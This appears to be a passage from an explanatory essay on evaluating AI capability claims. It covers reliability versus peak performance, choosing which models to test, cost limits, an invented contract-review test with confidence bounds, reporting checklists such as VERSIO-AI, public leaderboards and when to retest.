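chance of five right answers in a row = p⁵

If all the questions were equally hard, Astra would need to be right 91% of the time on each to reach 62.5%. But it probably gets some questions right every time and others only sometimes or never. Either way, an analyst who asks once can't be sure that a second attempt would give the same figure. Full Fact noticed a similar inconsistency in consumer chatbots, whose answers to some questions changed from one day to the next.

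Small error rates matter more on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. METR's time horizons normally require success only half the time, and Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* suggests that requiring much higher reliability could shrink a one-hour horizon to under six minutes.

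Even the ranking of the best models depends on the task. Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks, but OpenAI reports that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on a set of legal assignments where one invented citation means a score of zero. OpenAI had a reason to publish tests its own model wins, but the result still shows that Fable's lead doesn't extend to every kind of office work.

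### Peak capability and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that ordinary users need reliability more than peak performance. A travel assistant that books the right flight nine times in ten can clearly book flights, but few people would let it do so unsupervised. Wunderlich considers models that are sometimes right more dangerous for a business than those that always fail, because they may pass an evaluation and then fail with customers. Horrocks writes in *The Carwash Test* that voice assistants and automated systems usually act on the first answer, so the model gets no chance to correct itself.

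On this view, the failures people see every day are relevant evidence. Hong and colleagues make a version of this argument about jobs. Work that meets 65% of the standard may still be useful, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes, which may be why AI has affected the economy less than its benchmark scores would suggest.

One genuine success proves that a capability exists, while a failure may only reflect a weak model or a poor set-up. Once a machine has proved a hard theorem, wrong answers about car washes can't show that machines are unable to prove theorems, however many there are. Someone who had seen only Claude Sonnet 4.6's 20 wrong answers out of 20 might have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem at all, but with a different prompt it was right every time.

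Repeated failures are stronger evidence of the limits of current AI when they come from several of the strongest models working with good tools. The failures of the six models Epoch AI tested are therefore stronger evidence than one bad answer on a phone. A different prompt or harness might still have worked, and the failures are weak evidence about next year's models.

Much of the disagreement is about different uses. Suppose a person lets an AI try a job, checks the result, and does the job by hand if the result is wrong. If p is the chance that the result is good, then:

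expected human time = time to check + (1 − p) × time to do the job by hand

Using the AI saves time when p, its chance of success, is greater than the checking time divided by the time the job takes by hand. For a job that takes eight hours by hand, the AI has to succeed more than 25% of the time if checking takes two hours, and more than 87.5% of the time if checking takes seven.

When a computer can check a mathematical proof, people spend little time checking it, so a system that fails thousands of times before it succeeds can still be extremely valuable. Peak capability is the right thing to measure in that case. Checking a news summary properly, however, means reading the articles, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Most people won't do that, so they need a summary that is almost always right. The formula also doesn't include the harm from mistakes that nobody catches.

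Programmers therefore benefit from automatic checks in two ways. AI developers use the checks to train stronger models, and programmers can use them to catch many of the models' remaining errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a difficult colleague gets neither benefit, even with the most expensive subscription.

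## How to choose systems when judging AI progress

To find out whether AI can check a contract or prove a theorem, someone has to pick a system to test. The right choice depends on which of four claims they want to make, and testing the wrong system can make AI look weaker or stronger than it is.

### Matching the claim to the system

| Claim | Systems that represent it | Error if the tested system is too weak | Error if the tested system is too strong |
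|---|---|---|---|
| What is possible | The strongest system with good published evidence, released or not | Calling something impossible that a better system already does | Crediting AI alone with a result that needed human ideas or leaked answers |
| What can be bought | The strongest public models, at settings a customer can choose | Rejecting a tool that would do the job | Paying for a result that only an unreleased model or special set-up can produce |
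| What most people experience | The current free default, in the app, with no settings changed | Blaming today's product for faults its maker has already fixed | Assuming the public has help that only subscribers get |
| What is affordable at scale | The best model within a stated cost and time per task | Dropping a project that would have paid for itself | Approving a project that will cost too much to run |

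The best model may not be on sale, even if it is well known. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with 60 points, but Anthropic had switched the model off because of the US export order. The best model customers could use was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points.

Outsiders usually can't test the strongest unreleased systems, so they have to rely on published results for claims about what is possible. One verified success is enough to support such a claim. The other three claims are about how well a system usually works, so they need repeated tests.

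### Choosing and running a small panel

A panel of four or five systems covers most questions. In December 2026 it could include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, all run at high reasoning effort with tools. It should also include a free default, such as GPT-6 Luna in the ChatGPT app, and the best open-weight model available.

Testing models from two or three companies is better than testing one company's models because no company leads at everything, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking. If all the tested models fail at a task, the cause is less likely to be how one company trained its models.

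An open-weight model shows what people can run on their own hardware. It can also serve as a fixed reference, because a tester can keep the file and run exactly the same model a year later, after companies have withdrawn or changed their commercial models. The best choice changes quickly. In August 2026, Willison thought DeepSeek's latest V4 Flash might offer the most capability for its price. It takes up 167 gigabytes, far more than a gaming card can hold, so a smaller model, such as Qwen 3.8 27B, is a better choice for judging home use.

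The tester should set a cost limit per task before starting, because otherwise they can always give a failing system more attempts. Prices per token are a poor guide to this cost. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* describes a "blended" price that assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this comes to $5.88 per million tokens. That mix suits an agent that keeps rereading its files, but someone who submits 8,000 tokens of text once and gets back 15,000 tokens of reasoning and answer pays about 66 cents, or $29 per million tokens.

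Each system should do the task many times, and people should do the same task with the same information and a stated time limit. Without a human result, readers can't tell whether 60% is a poor score or higher than most professionals would get.

Comparisons over time should use the same type of model. GPT-5, run at high reasoning effort, scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025, while GPT-5.5 Instant, which was built for quick answers, scored 143.6 in May 2026. Comparing only these two scores could mislead someone into thinking that OpenAI's models had got worse.

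Comparing new flagship models with earlier ones shows how far the frontier has moved, but some of the gain may come from spending more on each answer. Comparing models at equal cost per task removes that effect but leaves out abilities that only expensive models have. The two methods can give very different results. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost, an improvement that comparing their scores alone would miss.

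### The deployment frontier

For claims about what is affordable at scale, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a "deployment frontier", the most capable model below a price limit:

price limit = 10 × price per token of the cheapest base model on sale that day

A base model here means one below the frontier tier. Their original plan capped the price of a base model at ten times that of the cheapest frontier model. But prices within the frontier tier usually differ by less than a factor of ten, so every frontier model would have counted as a base model. They changed the definition but never used the new one, because they lacked the past prices of all the models from 2022 to 2026.

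The idea is useful, but the formula could make the deployment frontier look less capable when AI gets cheaper. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.27 per million output tokens in August. If it were the cheapest base model, the limit would be $2.70, which excludes GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 and even the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at $4. If another company then launched a model at half DeepSeek's price, the limit would fall to $1.35, and more models would be excluded even though none had become more expensive.

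The factor of ten is also arbitrary. A search engine may be unable to spend a cent on an answer, while a law firm could easily spend $5 on a contract. And a limit per token doesn't account for how many tokens each model needs or how long the user has to wait.

Limiting the cost and time of each finished task avoids most of these problems. A shop might allow two cents and five seconds for each customer question, then choose the best model that meets both limits. But this shows only what a company could offer, which may be better than what its free users get.

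### An example with contracts

Suppose a small company wants to know whether AI can find errors in its supply contracts. The test and its results are invented.

The tester takes 30 contracts of about 6,000 words each and plants one serious error in each, such as a notice period on page 2 that contradicts the one on page 9. Each contract is about 8,000 tokens, so it fits even in the 16,000-token window that free ChatGPT accounts had in the spring. A system succeeds if it identifies the error and raises no more than two false alarms. The tester keeps the contracts private so that developers can't train on them. A lawyer reviews the same 30 contracts and has an hour for each.

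The third column gives the true success rates that fit each result reasonably well, at 95% confidence.

| System | Errors found | Plausible true rate | Wording that the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship A, high effort, with tools | 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% | "One of the best public models found most of the planted errors." |
| Flagship B, high effort, with tools | 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% | "Another also found most of them. The test can't show which is better." |
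| Open-weight model | 15 of 30 | 33% to 67% | "A model we can run ourselves found about half." |
| Free default, with extra reasoning | 12 of 30 | 25% to 58% | "Free users who ask for more reasoning get some help but can't rely on it." |
| Free default, no settings changed | 0 of 30 | 0% to 10% | "The free default found none, and probably finds fewer than one in ten." |
| Lawyer | 26 of 30 | 70% to 95% | "One lawyer with an hour per contract found most of them." |

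A result of 0 out of 30 doesn't prove that a system can never do the task. If the runs are independent, a system that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 30 about 21% of the time, so 0 out of 30 is quite compatible with a rate of 5%. At 10%, the chance falls to about 4%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact upper limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect:

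upper limit at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of runs)

If a system fails all 30 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this limit as 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, but the exact formula is better for very small samples. In the car-wash test, 33 models were wrong in all ten runs, but each could still have had a true success rate of up to 26%.

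The same limit applies to perfect scores. A system that found all 30 errors might still miss up to 10% of errors in the long run. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 contracts without a miss.

These limits account only for chance, not for a bad prompt, a missing tool or a contract that the app truncated. Medical trials that report no side effects raise a similar problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. The tester should therefore read some of the failed answers before attributing the failures to the model.

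Using 30 different contracts also matters, because 30 runs on one contract would show how consistently a system handles that contract but very little about how it handles others.

Both flagships found most of the errors, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI can't check contracts. But the results don't show that AI is as good as a lawyer, because the test included only one lawyer, the ranges are wide, and planted contradictions may be easier to find than a missing clause that the company needs.

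At 66 cents per contract, a flagship's 30 runs would cost about $20. The lawyer's 30 hours would cost far more, perhaps thousands of dollars. If that is too expensive, a smaller sample of human work is better than no human comparison.

### What to report about a test

Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist, VERSIO-AI, has 13 items. The right-hand column gives the main misunderstanding that each one helps to prevent.

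| Item | Misunderstanding it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | Treating several different models as one "GPT-4" |
| 2. Provider and access method | Confusing an app with the bare model |
| 3. Test dates | Assuming the test took place when the paper came out |
| 4. Model tier and the reason for choosing it | Taking a small model for its company's best |
| 5. Whether the claim is about the frontier, deployment or one tier | Judging the best AI by a cheap model |
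| 6. What the model was compared with | Calling a score good or bad without a reference |
| 7. Whether reasoning was on | Taking a quick answer for the model's best |
| 8. Reasoning effort | Treating a low setting as the limit |
| 9. Tools and search | Confusing what a model remembers with what it can find out |
| 10. Harness and number of turns | Crediting or blaming the model for the software around it |
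| 11. Prompting strategy | Taking an effect of wording for a lack of ability |
| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | Taking a lucky or unlucky answer as typical |
| 13. Whether the conclusion fits the evidence | Believing an abstract that claims more than the test showed |

Gringras and Salahshoor consider items 1, 5 and 7 the most important and suggest that journals reject papers that omit any of them. Most papers would need only about two more sentences to comply. But the checklist's separate specification bases rejection on items 1 and 3, and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

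The test date probably belongs among the essential items. With the model version and the date, a reader can look up how far the model was behind the frontier, even if the paper doesn't report it. Item 5 is easier to work out from the model's name, but including it makes researchers state what their conclusion covers. For a failed test, items 7 to 10 matter most because they show whether a better set-up might have worked.

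A short statement can cover all four items in these two rules. For the free default, the contract tester could write: "We tested the free version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI lists as GPT-6 Luna, from 1 to 3 December 2026, without pressing Think. Our conclusions are about what free users get by default."

Medicine already has several reporting guidelines for AI, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI for early tests of decision support, and TRIPOD-LLM for studies that develop or test prediction models. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of these five covers the most common kind of test, in which researchers give an existing model a set of questions and score its answers.

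That is true of the guidelines they discuss, but CHART, which they don't mention, comes much closer. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present it in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* as a checklist for studies of chatbots' health advice or summaries of medical evidence. They developed it with 531 people, including doctors, researchers and journal editors. Researchers who follow CHART report the model's version, how they accessed it, the exact dates and places of the queries, the prompts and all the answers. CHART is stricter than VERSIO-AI in some ways, but it has no item for reasoning, for the model's tier or for whether the conclusion concerns the best AI or a cheap model.

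*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, February 2026) is another guideline, and it covers medical studies of language models more broadly. A medical researcher could use CHART and add VERSIO-AI's items on tier, reasoning and tools. Gringras and Salahshoor would prefer existing guidelines to absorb their items.

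Researchers tend to report what is easy to report. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 studies in leading medical journals. It found that 96.9% gave the model's version and about half gave the query date, but only 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. A checklist can correct this kind of omission, but it can't fix a badly designed test. VERSIO-AI is too new for anyone to know whether it will change what researchers do, though Huo and colleagues point to evidence that earlier medical guidelines improved reporting.

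### What public trackers measure

Public rankings can help a tester choose which systems to test and decide when that selection is out of date, but none of the four main rankings measures a free app as people use it.

| Tracker | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability across 41 benchmarks | Cost, consumer apps and many small models |
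| METR's time horizon | The length of mostly software tasks that a model completes half the time | Most other work, and the high reliability that many users need |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Office work, programming, science and general knowledge, with cost and time per task | Chat apps, and tasks unlike its nine tests |
| Human-preference rankings, such as Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | Whether the answer is correct, and most long tasks |

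The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best of these for comparisons over several years, since it connects benchmarks from different periods. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, the index uses the highest, which favours generous settings. Epoch AI also tests frontier models first, and a comment on its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that coverage of smaller models is "spottier", which is a drawback for anyone studying free products. A model that specialises in one field, such as medicine, may score low and still be very good in that field. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for programming and mathematics.

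METR's time horizon is the easiest measure to relate to work because it expresses the length of a task as the time a person would take to do it. It suits questions about programming agents but is a poor choice for judging a news summary or a voice assistant.

Artificial Analysis is the most useful for questions about cost. Its main index gives equal weight to four areas, so the total can hide large differences between them. In Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the open-weight Mistral Large 4 scores 26 overall, but 40.6 for office work and 13 for science. Scores also depend on the index version. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 66 on one version and 49 on another, so a chart that mixes versions could show a drop when nothing had changed. The Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, which may not be the default.

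Human-preference rankings come closest to ordinary chat, because people choose between two answers without a fixed marking scheme. Their broad ordering of models is similar to that of benchmarks. Across 53 models, Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.93 between Chatbot Arena ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a high correlation across models of very different strength can hide disagreements about models of similar strength.

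A gap in these ratings can also be converted into a preference rate:

chance that people prefer the stronger model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

In Gringras and Salahshoor's data, the typical paper tested a model 94 points below the best one. With a gap that size, people would choose the better model's answer about 63% of the time. Someone who chats with both models might therefore hardly notice a difference that matters a lot for long or difficult tasks.

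### Dating a finding and testing again

A finding about an AI product needs a date. For commercial models that change during a study, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends reporting the company's version label, the exact period of use and any changes the company announced in that time. It also recommends keeping the inputs and answers so that readers can still interpret the result after the model is no longer available. If the company doesn't promise to keep the version stable, the study should say so.

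How soon to repeat a test depends on the claim. For a claim about the frontier, the tester can decide how many ECI points the frontier may gain before repeating the test, then convert those points into months in the same way as a capability lag. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that one model generation equals about 12 points, based on four pairs of models whose gaps ranged from 9.9 to 16.3. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier advances by one generation in about ten months. For a task that the best models failed, it seems reasonable to repeat the test after half a generation (about five months), or sooner if a clearly stronger model comes out.

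For software tasks, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives a rough idea of when a retest might succeed:

months until half of attempts succeed = 3.6 × log₂(task length ÷ current time horizon)

If a task takes a skilled person 100 hours and the current horizon is 27 hours, AI should be able to do the task about seven months from now, assuming that the trend continues and the task resembles METR's test tasks. A task that AI nearly completed is worth retesting sooner than one it failed completely.

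Claims about free products can go out of date faster. OpenAI changed the default model in ChatGPT's free version six times between August 2025 and October 2026, or about once every two to three months. Before publishing a claim about the free version, a writer should check the release notes and repeat the test if the default has changed. Writers should recheck successes as well as failures, because a product can get worse while keeping the same name.

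Researchers could keep a slowly published study up to date by running the same questions on the newest flagship just before publication and reporting both results. In the contract example, this would cost about $20. For papers already published, readers can use FrontierLag, a free web tool by Gringras and Salahshoor that estimates from a paper's identifier how far its model was behind the frontier. The tool doesn't test whether a newer model would succeed, but readers who have the original questions can run them on one to find out.
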